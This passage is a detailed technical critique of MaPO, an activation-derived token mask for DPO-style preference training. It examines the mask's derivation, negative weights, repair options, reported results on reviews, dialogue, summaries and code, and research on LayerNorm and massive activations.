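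$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (G-1)\,r}{G}}.$$

With 108 sites, this is 1 if all sites agree perfectly, 0.46 if the average correlation is 0.2, and 0.10 if the sites are uncorrelated. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce very different training strengths in different models. Christopoulou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for DPO, TDPO and MaPO in their summarisation experiments, which does not ensure that the three methods were compared at equal strength.

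### Dependence on the current and later tokens

The derivation also requires a token's weight to depend only on what comes before it. Christopoulou and colleagues note that the activation at step $t$ contains information about earlier tokens, but their notation allows two readings of "step $t$". If it means the position of token $t$, the activation also contains information about token $t$, because a transformer computes the vector at each position partly from the token there and uses it to predict the next one. That would violate the requirement. If it means the step that predicts token $t$, the activation comes from the previous position and the requirement is met.

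Standardising breaks the condition under either reading, because $\mu_g$ and $s_g$ depend on the whole response. Suppose the review ends in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop, whose averages are 1.4 at the attention site and 1.3 at the feed-forward site. The activations at the four words stay the same, since information flows only forwards, but their weights become -0.15, -0.64, -0.86 and -0.09, and the exclamation mark gets 1.75. Changing the final token lowers the weight on "dull" from 0.90 to slightly below zero.

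As a result, identical openings no longer cancel as they do in DPO. If the version with the full stop is chosen and the version with the exclamation mark is rejected, the DPO loss acts directly only on the punctuation. Under MaPO, "dull" has a weight of 0.90 in the chosen response and -0.09 in the rejected one, so a net weight of 0.99 pushes its probability up strongly, even though the pair contains no information about whether people like the word.

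It also means that the loss doesn't correspond to an objective with any single weighted penalty. The best policy at "The film was" depends on the weight there, but the formula gives that context different weights depending on how the review continues.

### What the published versions leave open

It is unconfirmed whether the experiments used these weights as printed. The October 2024 text of *SparsePO* describes no step that clips or rescales them. It mentions scaling to between 0 and 1 only for coloured displays of rewards and KL values in sample reviews. The abstract of the 2025 version, by Christopoulou and colleagues, still lists masks "derived from the reference model itself" but gives no formula, so the formula may have changed.

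The code would settle this for the experiments, but its release is also unconfirmed. The 2024 plan was to put it in a folder of a larger research repository. In July 2026, the GitHub overview of Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, where most of the team worked, showed no separate SparsePO repository, but it displayed only some of the lab's 23 repositories and none of their folders.

How to interpret the results depends heavily on whether MaPO clips the token weights. Clipping makes it a form of weighted DPO that ignores below-average tokens. Otherwise, it is a different method that trains on a contrast between tokens of the same response.

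### Possible repairs

Several simple functions turn the weights into non-negative numbers while keeping their order, apart from ties. Four of them give these results for the original sentence:

| Token | As printed | Clipped at 0 | Min-max | Softmax × 5 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| film | -0.36 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| was | -0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
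| dull | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.06 | 0.71 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Clipping replaces negative weights with 0. It is the smallest change and gives a sparse mask, as the learned version of *SparsePO* does. But it discards every token below the average, often about half the response, whether or not the preference depends on it. The derivation also does not allow weights of exactly 0, which a small minimum such as 0.05 would avoid. Clipping also weakens the overall training signal, with an average weight of 0.24 in the example, compared with 1 in DPO. *ConfPO* (2025), which trains only on selected tokens, divides the sum over those tokens by their number, so discarding tokens does not by itself shrink the total. Scaling MaPO's clipped weights to an average of 1 would have a similar effect, giving "The" a weight of 1.28 and "dull" 3.72.

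Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest weight and divides by the range, so the lowest weight in every response becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, even if the activations hardly vary. An outlier also pushes the other weights closer together. In the version with the exclamation mark, "dull" drops from 1 to 0.30.

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each weight and divides by the total. Every result is positive, and multiplying by the number of tokens makes the average 1. Without that multiplication, the average weight in a response of 270 tokens would be 1/270, and training would hardly change the model at the usual values of $\beta$. Softmax also needs a temperature, a number that divides the weights before exponentiation, and the activations give no basis for choosing it. In the example, "dull" counts 5.7 times as much as "was" at a temperature of 1 and 32 times as much at 0.5.

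Applying the logistic function $\sigma$ to each weight separately gives numbers strictly between 0 and 1, without requiring a minimum or any other tokens. However, the contrast is weaker, with "dull" getting only 2.4 times the weight of "was".

None of these functions removes the influence of later tokens, which enters when MaPO standardises. A developer could instead measure $\mu_g$ and $s_g$ once for each site on a large sample of text, use those values for every response, and then apply clipping or the logistic function. Identical openings would then get identical weights, so they would cancel again. But some responses would have high weights throughout and others low ones, perhaps because of their topic or style, and pairs with high weights would count more in training. Standardising the chosen and rejected responses together would also restore the cancellation, but each weight would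 still depend on later tokens and on the other response.

The weights no longer depend on the current token if each token takes its weight from the position before it, with the first response token taking its weight from the end of the prompt. "Dull" would then get the weight that now belongs to "was". This satisfies the derivation, but the weight can no longer reflect the word itself, which the method seems to need. Any mask that meets the condition must give "dull" and "great" the same weight after "The film was", because they have the same context. Such a mask can only mark places where an important word is likely to come.

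Christopoulou and colleagues motivate their method with specific words, such as toxic terms that lead people to reject a response. A weight based on the token itself suits that purpose better, which may justify giving up an exact derivation. Negative weights are harder to defend, because they reverse the effect of the preference label on part of every response. Combining shifting, fixed statistics and the logistic function would meet all the conditions, but the 2024 experiments did not include that combination or any other variant of MaPO. The only alternative masks they included were learned masks and a mask of random numbers.

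### Signed means, absolute means and norms

MaPO is supposed to give more weight to tokens that activate the model strongly, but a signed mean is a poor measure of strength because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, the vector (3, -3, 2, -2) has a mean of 0 and would rank below (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a mean of 0.5, even though the first vector's entries are all larger in magnitude.

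The mean of the absolute values and the norm both avoid the cancellation. The mean of the absolute values is 2.5 for the first vector and 0.5 for the second. The norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is 5.1 for the first and 1 for the second. Squaring makes the norm more sensitive to a few very large entries, which do occur in real models.

A signed mean measures how far a vector extends in the direction whose entries are all equal. Activation vectors in GPT-2 Large have 1,280 dimensions, and MaPO measures them along only this one direction. Christopoulou and colleagues say that interpretability research inspired the method, and cite work on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction has a recognisable meaning. MaPO instead fixes one direction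 in advance, and there is no obvious reason why that direction should have anything to do with preferences. In GPT-2, LayerNorm also removes this component of the residual stream before the next step uses it.

Changing the average does not remove negative weights, because standardising subtracts the mean whatever the inputs are. With norms or absolute means, a developer could skip standardising and instead divide each token's value by the response's average. Norms of 2, 4 and 6 would give weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are positive and average 1. But if the norms differ by only a few percent, all weights will be close to 1 and the loss will be almost the same as without a mask.

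### Which layers count

MaPO counts every site equally, but the sites can still differ in influence. Each layer makes a limited change to the residual stream, so residual values are often similar in neighbouring layers, while attention and feed-forward outputs can vary more. In an extreme case, suppose that all 36 residual sites in GPT-2 Large agree perfectly and the other 72 sites are unrelated to them and to one another. The residual sites then contribute a standard deviation of 0.33 to the weights, and the other sites together contribute only 0.08. The mask could therefore largely reflect the residual stream, even though it uses sites from across the network.

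The closest evidence on which layers to use comes from Christopoulou and colleagues, who trained models with 410 million parameters on about 7,000 preference pairs. They compared a learned mask that took all layers as input with one that took only the last. The average score on a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks was 7.74 with all layers and 7.03 with the last layer. Most of the gain came from instruction following, and the last layer did better on one test of expert knowledge. This is modest support for using all layers, and it may not carry over to MaPO, because training can reduce a learned mask's reliance on useless layers, whereas MaPO includes them in its average at full weight.

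Huang and colleagues derive their weights from attention in the last layer only. The first token of a response receives far more attention than its neighbours. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it received 12.55% of the attention and the second token 3.35%. So in responses of at least five tokens, they set the first token's weight to an average share, one divided by the number of tokens. MaPO's formula has no such exception, so "The" in the worked example keeps whatever weight the activations give it.

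### Which tokens enter the statistics

The printed formula standardises over the response only. Because the reference model processes the prompt and response as one sequence, it would be easy to include the prompt by mistake, and the consequences could be severe. Adding a single prompt token to the example, with averages of 4.0 at the attention site and 4.5 at the feed-forward site, raises the mean at both sites to 1.0, which is higher than the average for any response token. The five weights become -0.32, -0.52, -0.58, -0.35 and -0.44.

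If every weight were negative, training would push the model against the preferences. This is a practical concern because high values are common at the start of a sequence. Clipping would not help, since it would set all five weights to 0. The filler tokens used to make the responses in a batch equal in length can also distort the statistics, so the code has to exclude both these tokens and the high values at the start.

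### Storing the weights

MaPO's weights never change during training, so developers can compute them in advance and store them with the dataset. *ConfPO* selects tokens using signals from the model being trained. These signals change during training, so the selection can't be computed in advance, but it needs no extra computation.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation of DPO, already has a similar option to compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. The option does not work with streamed datasets or with the setting that updates the reference model during training. Precomputed MaPO weights would not work with that setting either, because updating the reference model changes its activations. The weights also depend on the exact text, so changing the prompt template or lowering the length limit would require computing them again.

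In plain DPO, a developer can store the reference model's log-probabilities and then remove the model from memory. This is harder with MaPO's loss, because each KL term needs the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For a response of 270 tokens, these probabilities take up about 27 megabytes at two bytes each, while the weights take up about one kilobyte. A developer who stores the weights will therefore probably still run the reference model at every training step, unless the loss drops the KL terms.

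## What training with the activation mask achieved

Christopoulou and colleagues trained models with MaPO on four tasks: film reviews, dialogue, summaries and computer programs. The largest model had only 6 billion parameters. The results below come from the October 2024 version of *SparsePO*. MaPO did well on film reviews but trailed DPO on programs. The dialogue and summary experiments provide little evidence for or against it.

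The film-review, dialogue and summary experiments started from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on example texts. All four experiments compared MaPO with DPO, both versions of TDPO and at least one learned mask. Some also included SimPO, which has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, or DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model.

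### Film reviews

The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Each prompt was the first 5 to 8 tokens of an IMDB review. The fine-tuned model wrote two continuations of each prompt, and a sentiment classifier marked the more positive one as chosen. The same classifier then scored the trained models, so the experiment tests how well each method optimises a known target, without human judgement.

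A model could earn a high score by writing "wonderful" over and over, so Christopoulou and colleagues plotted the score, which they call the reward, against the KL divergence from the reference model. They trained models with each method at 17 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 20, and sampled a continuation for each test prompt every 100 training steps. Each of these checkpoints is one point in the plot. A method's frontier is the line through those of its points for which no other point has both a higher reward and a lower divergence. For example, if three checkpoints have divergences of 5, 8 and 10 and rewards of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.90, only the first and third lie on the frontier, because the second has a higher divergence and a lower reward than the first.

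According to Christopoulou and colleagues, MaPO "notably dominates the frontier at moderate divergence levels". It reached higher rewards than DPO and similar rewards to SimPO and the first version of TDPO, both of which diverged further from the reference model. DPOP stayed close to the reference model but had lower rewards. The learned masks covered a much wider range of divergence than any other method. They matched MaPO's reward when the log-ratio and the KL term had separate masks, and did slightly worse when the two terms shared one.

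This is the best result for MaPO, and a frontier is a suitable way to test it. The same $\beta$ can train MaPO and DPO at different strengths, but a frontier accounts for this by comparing them at the same divergence. However, a frontier keeps only each method's best-scoring checkpoints, which favors lucky ones, and the plot has no error bars or repeated runs to show how much luck contributed.

MaPO's printed formula gives negative weights to tokens with below-average activation. If the experiment used these weights, training pushed about half of the tokens in the wrong direction, and the model still learned to write positive reviews. That would mean a contrast between strongly and weakly activated tokens is enough to teach sentiment. If the code clipped the negative weights to zero, the result shows only that training works without the below-average tokens on this task.

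Sentiment is a favourable case for any token weighting, since a few words often decide whether a review is positive. Christopoulou and colleagues printed coloured displays of two sample reviews for TDPO and the learned masks, but none for MaPO, so the displays don't show whether MaPO gave those words large weights. In the positive review, the version with separate learned masks concentrated on phrases such as "watch it again", while the shared mask also gave weight to some less relevant words. MaPO's higher reward does not show that its weights fell on similar phrases, because unequal weights can change training in other ways.

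### Dialogue

For dialogue, Christopoulou and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia 1.4B and an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies for one epoch (one pass through the data) and then ran each preference method for three epochs.

The evaluation used six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Five cover reasoning and knowledge, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The sixth, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. IFEval counts twice in the average, as the share of individual instructions the model follows and as the share of prompts for which it follows all of them. In the table, the column for the other five benchmarks shows the plain mean of their scores.

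| Method | Other five benchmarks | IFEval, instructions | IFEval, prompts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.94 | 25.90 | 14.97 | 7.22 |
| DPO | 1.64 | 21.46 | 10.54 | 5.74 |
| TDPO, first version | 1.87 | 20.62 | 9.98 | 5.71 |
| TDPO, second version | 2.09 | 18.47 | 8.32 | 5.32 |
| SimPO | 1.80 | 19.90 | 9.24 | 5.45 |
| DPOP | 2.05 | 20.02 | 9.06 | 5.62 |
| MaPO | 1.96 | 22.78 | 12.57 | 6.45 |
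| Learned mask, shared | 2.28 | 22.78 | 12.38 | 6.65 |
| Learned masks, separate | 1.95 | 22.78 | 11.28 | 6.25 |

All three masks had a higher overall average than every other preference method, with the shared learned mask first and MaPO second. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that the masks balance alignment and reasoning better than the alternatives.

However, the scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. The leaderboard rescales its multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. On the science questions, DPO, both versions of TDPO and all three masks scored 0. MaPO had the best mathematics score, 0.91, but this means it solved 12 of the leaderboard's 1,324 problems, compared with 8 for DPO and 4 for the fine-tuned model.

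About two thirds of MaPO's lead over DPO comes from IFEval. On the other five benchmarks, MaPO's mean is below those of DPOP and the second version of TDPO. MaPO followed every instruction in 68 of IFEval's 541 prompts, compared with 57 for DPO. This difference of 2 percentage points is about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent. The true error is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same prompts, but a second training run could still reverse the order. In a separate test with a smaller model, a mask of random numbers came within a point of the learned mask on these benchmarks.

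The fine-tuned model beat every model that went on to preference training, so a method could beat the others simply by changing the model less. This explanation is plausible for the learned masks, which were trained at half the learning rate of the other methods. Whether it applies to MaPO depends on how far the policy moved, and Christopoulou and colleagues did not report the KL divergence for this experiment.

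The preference pairs were meant to train the model to give helpful and harmless replies, but the benchmarks test reasoning, knowledge and the ability to follow formal instructions. These benchmarks can show side effects of preference training, but the 2024 paper contains no measurement of whether MaPO made the model more helpful or less harmful than DPO did.

### Summaries

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, the largest of the four models, with 6 billion parameters. Christopoulou and colleagues trained it on 40,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They left out pairs whose summaries differed in length by more than 100 words, so that length would have less influence on training. To save memory, they compressed the model's parameters to four bits each, froze them, and trained small additional matrices.

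For the evaluation, the models wrote five summaries for each of 120 posts at four temperatures (a higher temperature makes the sampling more random). ROUGE-L and BERTScore measured relevance. ROUGE-L is based on shared sequences of words, while BERTScore compares meanings using another language model's representations. Self-BLEU measured how much the summaries of the same post overlap, so a lower value means more variety. EDNA combines variety with faithfulness, which is whether the post supports the summary's claims.

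The learned mask produced more relevant summaries than the baselines at a similar level of variety, but scored worse on EDNA. The differences shrank as the temperature rose, and all methods scored about the same at a temperature of 1. Christopoulou and colleagues plotted MaPO's scores alongside the others but did not discuss them or give the numbers, so the experiment provides little additional evidence for MaPO.

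The learned mask was also trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the other methods. With only one value per method, the results don't trace a frontier, and a difference between two methods may reflect how far training moved each model from the reference model. DPO would probably have moved further too with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

### Programs

MaPO did worse than DPO in programming, which gave the clearest numerical comparison between the two. StarCoder-1B, a model with one billion parameters, wrote 100 solutions to each training and validation problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Solutions that passed all the tests for their problem could serve as chosen responses, and those that failed as rejected responses. Only 183 training problems had at least two passing solutions and one failing one. Christopoulou and colleagues trained the model on these for 30 epochs,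 drawing new pairs of solutions at random in each epoch.

They tested the models on 500 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems. The metric, pass@k, estimates how often at least one of $k$ sampled solutions passes all the tests:

| Test | StarCoder-1B | DPO | TDPO, first version | TDPO, second version | SimPO | MaPO | Learned mask, shared | Learned masks, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
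| HumanEval, pass@1 | 12.22 | 14.61 | 14.46 | 13.30 | 14.55 | 14.12 | 14.15 | 14.39 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 24.69 | 28.42 | 27.42 | 26.06 | 27.74 | 27.30 | 27.32 | 28.29 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 38.41 | 46.34 | 46.34 | 45.73 | 45.73 | 42.07 | 42.68 | 44.51 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 17.83 | 21.36 | 21.58 | 19.93 | 22.89 | 20.93 | 20.92 | 19.81 |
| MBPP, pass@10 | 39.94 | 44.71 | 44.48 | 42.51 | 43.63 | 43.63 | 44.25 | 43.71 |
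| MBPP, pass@100 | 59.60 | 62.40 | 61.60 | 62.00 | 59.20 | 62.20 | 64.80 | 62.00 |

MaPO improved on the original model in all six rows but trailed DPO in all six. Most of the gaps were small. On MBPP at 100 samples, for example, DPO solved 312 problems and MaPO solved 311. The largest gap was on HumanEval at 100 samples, where DPO solved 76 problems and MaPO solved 69, the fewest of any trained model.

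An unsuitable $\beta$ probably doesn't explain the gap, because Christopoulou and colleagues tried eight values for each method and kept the one that performed best on HumanEval. Selecting $\beta$ this way probably makes every method's HumanEval scores somewhat too high, but they used the same procedure for MaPO and DPO.

The result also counts against the idea that masks make responses more varied. Success at 100 samples depends partly on variety, since 100 near-copies of one wrong solution all fail, and on HumanEval all three masked models scored below every other trained model at 100 samples. On MBPP, the shared learned mask had the best score at 100 samples, 64.80, which Christopoulou and colleagues see as a possible sign of variety.

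They attribute the weak results to the difficulty of saying which tokens make a program run correctly, since a mistake in the function name, indentation or return value can make it fail. As evidence, they note that few of the log-ratio weights in the learned masks were zero for programs, so most tokens kept some influence. For film reviews, about 80% of these weights were zero at the start of training, although the share later fell to as little as 20% in some runs.

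This explanation suggests that MaPO is also at a disadvantage when nearly every token matters, because the weights should then be nearly equal, as in DPO. A learned mask can move towards equal weights during training, but MaPO's weights as printed cannot, because they sum to zero. Clipping them would still discard every below-average token. MaPO therefore distinguishes between tokens just as sharply when the preference depends on the whole text as when it depends on one word.

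### The win rates reported in 2025

The revised version of *SparsePO* has stronger headline results. In the October 2025 abstract, Christopoulou and colleagues report gains of 10 win-rate points in summarisation and 3 in dialogue. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response to a competing one. It measures preference more directly than ROUGE or the leaderboard benchmarks, and the 2024 text had no win rates.

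The abstract attributes these gains to "our method" and does not specify which mask, judge or competing model was used. It mentions both kinds of mask but describes the method as learning to weight tokens, and the 2024 text used the name SparsePO for the learned mask and MaPO for the activation mask. The gains therefore probably come from the learned mask, and citing them as evidence for MaPO without confirmation would be a mistake.

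The summary results also seem to have changed. In 2024, the learned mask improved relevance but reduced faithfulness, whereas according to the abstract published in November 2025, the method achieves its gains without reducing either. Either the experiments, metrics or baselines changed, or the new statement refers to a different comparison. The abstract's list of tasks no longer includes code generation, where MaPO did worst against DPO.

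### Replications and later use

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated MaPO. Other researchers who take up *SparsePO* use the learned mask instead. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025), a theoretical paper that fits several preference methods into one general loss, includes *SparsePO* but describes only learned masks. Dutulescu and colleagues compared GAW-PO with three other token-weighting methods, none of them from *SparsePO*.

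Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested *SparsePO* on larger models than the original experiments in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. They used the learned mask, since their settings include penalties on the mask's own parameters, which only a learned mask has. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of the models' own responses, ranked by a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by another language model, the learned mask had a win rate of 51.10% with Qwen, compared with 49.72% for DPO, and 51.40% with Llama, compared with 50.43%. Each figure has a stated uncertainty of around 0.7 points, so neither gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. But the learned mask beat DPO on all four of their metrics with both models, which makes a small real advantage more likely.

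Results for the same method can also differ greatly between research groups. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Saini and colleagues measured AlpacaEval win rates of 50.00% for TDPO and 50.43% for DPO. Huang and colleagues started from a model of the same name and got 37.74 for TDPO and 49.02 for DPO. The two groups used different training settings, and no one has checked how sensitive MaPO is to such choices.

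Unlike the learned mask, the method that Saini and colleagues propose resembles MaPO in using a fixed rule that ignores the preference labels, but it does not use activations. It gives a weight of 0 to the roughly 50 most frequent tokens in the training responses, mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of", and a weight of 1 to all others. This mask reached 52.78% on AlpacaEval with Qwen and 53.06% with Llama, ahead of both DPO and the learned mask. A fixed mask can therefore compete with a learned one, at least in these tests, but the results were sensitive to the number of tokens masked. With Llama, the win rate fell to 48.15% when about 25 tokens were masked instead of 50, and to 42.70%, well below DPO, when about 100 were masked.

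## What large activations mark

MaPO rests on the idea that the tokens which activate the reference model strongly are also the tokens on which the preference depends. This idea combines four assumptions:

- The average of a vector's entries measures how strongly a token activates the model.
- Strong activation means a large effect on the model's output.
- A large effect on the output means relevance to the preference.
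- Activations from the frozen model remain a good guide while the policy changes.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and each failure shows up differently in a printed mask (a list of a response's tokens with their weights). Most of the evidence comes from research on how transformers work and how to run them efficiently, and very little comes from preference training.

### The average and layer normalisation

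In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, a signed average has no effect on anything the model computes afterward. This is a more basic defect than positive and negative entries cancelling out.

Leaving out its learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns a vector $x$ into

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{s(x)},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the entries, $s(x)$ their standard deviation and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. Adding a number $k$ to every entry raises the mean by $k$ and leaves every deviation from the mean unchanged, so

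$$\text{LN}(x + k\mathbf{1}) = \text{LN}(x).$$

GPT-2 and Pythia apply LayerNorm to the residual stream before every attention step, every feed-forward step and the final prediction. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the mean of the residual stream never reaches these steps. Jiang, Gu and colleagues used this fact in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) to rewrite such models so that the residual stream always has zero mean, and proved that the rewritten models compute the same outputs.

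The argument also covers the attention and feed-forward outputs, because the model only ever adds them to the residual stream. Their means add to a mean that nothing uses. To rewrite a model, Jiang and colleagues subtract from each output weight matrix $A$ the mean of every column:

$$\hat A = A - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T A.$$

They treat the bias terms and the token embeddings in the same way. After this change, all the averages that MaPO records are zero, so its formula divides zero by zero. Adding a matrix $\mathbf{1}v^T$ to $A$ instead shifts all entries of the output by the same amount and can make the averages follow almost any pattern. So two models that give every text the same probability can have completely different MaPO masks.

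Pre-training does little to make the average meaningful. The loss doesn't depend on it, so the gradient with respect to a layer's output sums to zero over the entries, and plain gradient descent would leave the column means of $A$ at their random starting values. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so the means drift as a side effect. The average may still correlate with something useful, because the model computes it from the same inputs as everything else, but training doesn't reward that correlation. All four models in the 2024 *SparsePO* experiments use LayerNorm.

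RMSNorm, which Llama models use, does not subtract the mean, so the argument fails for them. For example, LayerNorm turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into (-1.22, 0, 1.22), while RMSNorm turns them into (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) and (0.91, 1.00, 1.08), respectively.

It also fails for activations inside the feed-forward step. The widened vector enters the output projection $W$ without normalisation, so adding $k$ to every entry changes the output by $kW\mathbf{1}$. GPT-2's non-linear function also never returns a value below about -0.17, so there are no large negative entries to cancel the positive ones. Christopoulou and colleagues don't make clear whether they recorded the output of this function. If they did, the signed average is more defensible at those sites.

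The average of a vector's entries equals their root mean square times $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vector and the vector of ones. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured this angle in seven models on a million tokens from Wikipedia. The mean angle was 89.9° in Pythia-1.4B, 88.7° in GPT-J and 90.0° in Llama-3-8B. At 90°, the average of the entries is exactly zero. In the Llama model the angle had a standard deviation of 0.15°, so a typical average is about 0.3% of the size of a typical entry. Standardising then magnifies these small differences to the same scale as any others.

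GPT-2 XL was the exception, at 101.5°, so the average is about -20% of a typical entry. If the angle were the same for all tokens, a longer vector would have a lower average, and at the residual sites MaPO would rank tokens in reverse order of strength. The angle varies by about 3°, so the reversal would be only partial. GPT-2 Large, which Christopoulou and colleagues trained on film reviews, was not among the seven models.

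Printing the norm of each token's vector next to its weight reveals this failure. If the norms and weights rank the tokens in unrelated or opposite orders, the weights do not measure strength.

### Massive activations

Replacing the average with a norm solves that problem but makes another more visible. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value is around 2,000 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive, and these always occur in the same two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions.

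The tokens that carry them depend on the model:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token of the sequence | GPT-2, MPT, Llama 2 13B |
| First token, and the first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| First token, punctuation and newlines, and some words such as "and", "of" and "from" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting the four values in Llama 2 7B to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts kept accuracy at 68.94%. The model needs these values to perform well, but they are the same whatever the text is about, so they act as constants located at certain tokens.

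*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token is affected so consistently. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward step strongly amplifies. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, and the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines are affected in a similar way, because many early attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself. Near the end of the network, another step cancels the massive values by adding opposite ones. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to one entry in the input of one feed-forward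 step. The entry's position is fixed for each model, so a developer could use it to find the affected tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that in Llama 2 7B, amplified tokens become nearly identical once the model normalises them, losing most of what distinguished a full stop from the first word of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models keep their constants at punctuation because it has little meaning to lose. If so, a very large activation would mark a token whose content the model can overwrite with little loss, which is close to the opposite of what MaPO needs.

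This is more worrying because Saini and colleagues' frequency mask improved on DPO by ignoring punctuation and common function words. In the models in the last row of the table, a norm-based mask could put its largest weights on such tokens.

The locations of massive activations vary across models and layers, so excluding a fixed list of tokens is not a reliable remedy. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, also found them on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that replace much of the usual attention with a kind that needs less computation. In these models, the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next.

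Vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, have similar outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in large CLIP and DINOv2 models, at patches that varied from image to image. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues had proposed adding a few learnable tokens, called registers, that don't represent any part of the image. They suspected that registers collect information about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations occurred in one register and in none of the patches. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all the register values, at every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the four models they tested.

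Outlier dimensions, unlike massive activations, have large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 of them in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations. Standardising removes the constant part of such a dimension, but its fluctuations can still dominate an average. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few dimensions in GPT-2's penultimate layer, with values of up to 3,000, dominated several standard measures of similarity. A single entry of 3,000 adds 2.3 to the average of a vector with 1,280 entries. When a few dimensions dominate, a mask computed from them alone looks almost the same as one computed from all dimensions, which makes the problem detectable.

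### One extreme token in a response

Standardising does not tame an extreme value. Suppose that at one site $T-1$ tokens have the same value $a$ and one token has $a+h$, with $h$ positive. The mean is $a + h/T$, so the extreme token lies $h(T-1)/T$ above it and the others lie $h/T$ below it. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{h^2(T-1)^2}{T^2} + (T-1)\frac{h^2}{T^2}\right]} = \frac{h\sqrt{T-1}}{T}.$$

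Dividing by the standard deviation gives the extreme token a standardised value of $\sqrt{T-1}$ and every other token $-1/\sqrt{T-1}$. In a response of 101 tokens, these are 10 and -0.1. The values do not depend on the size of $h$, so an excess of 5 gives the same result as an excess of 5,000. A negative $h$ reverses the signs.

Ordinary tokens also differ from one another, but an extreme token makes those differences small relative to the overall standard deviation. If 100 ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1 and one extreme token lies 100 above their mean, the overall standard deviation is about 10. A difference of 1 between two ordinary tokens then shrinks from 1 standard deviation to about 0.1.

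Whether the usual repairs help depends on the direction of the outlier. The table gives the weight of the extreme token, followed by that of each of the other 100, for a mask with a single site:

| Repair | Extreme value high | Extreme value low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and -0.1 | -10 and 0.1 |
| Clipped at 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 and 0.1 |
| Min-max | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Softmax × 101 | 100.6 and 0.004 | 0.00004 and 1.01 |
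| Logistic | 1.00 and 0.48 | 0.00005 and 0.52 |

Clipping, min-max scaling and softmax all reduce the training signal to practically one token when there is a high outlier, and give all the other tokens nearly equal weights when there is a low one. The logistic function works best with outliers because it gives no token more than about twice the weight of an average one.

Massive activations can raise or lower the mean of a token's activations. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, the two massive values in Llama 2 7B average 2,557 and -1,507, which together raise the mean of the 4,096 entries by 0.26. In Llama 2 13B, the values are -1,278 and -788, which lower the mean of the 5,120 entries by 0.40. The other entries mostly cancel, so a signed average would rank the affected token highest in the 7B model and lowest in the 13B model, while a norm would rank it highest in both.

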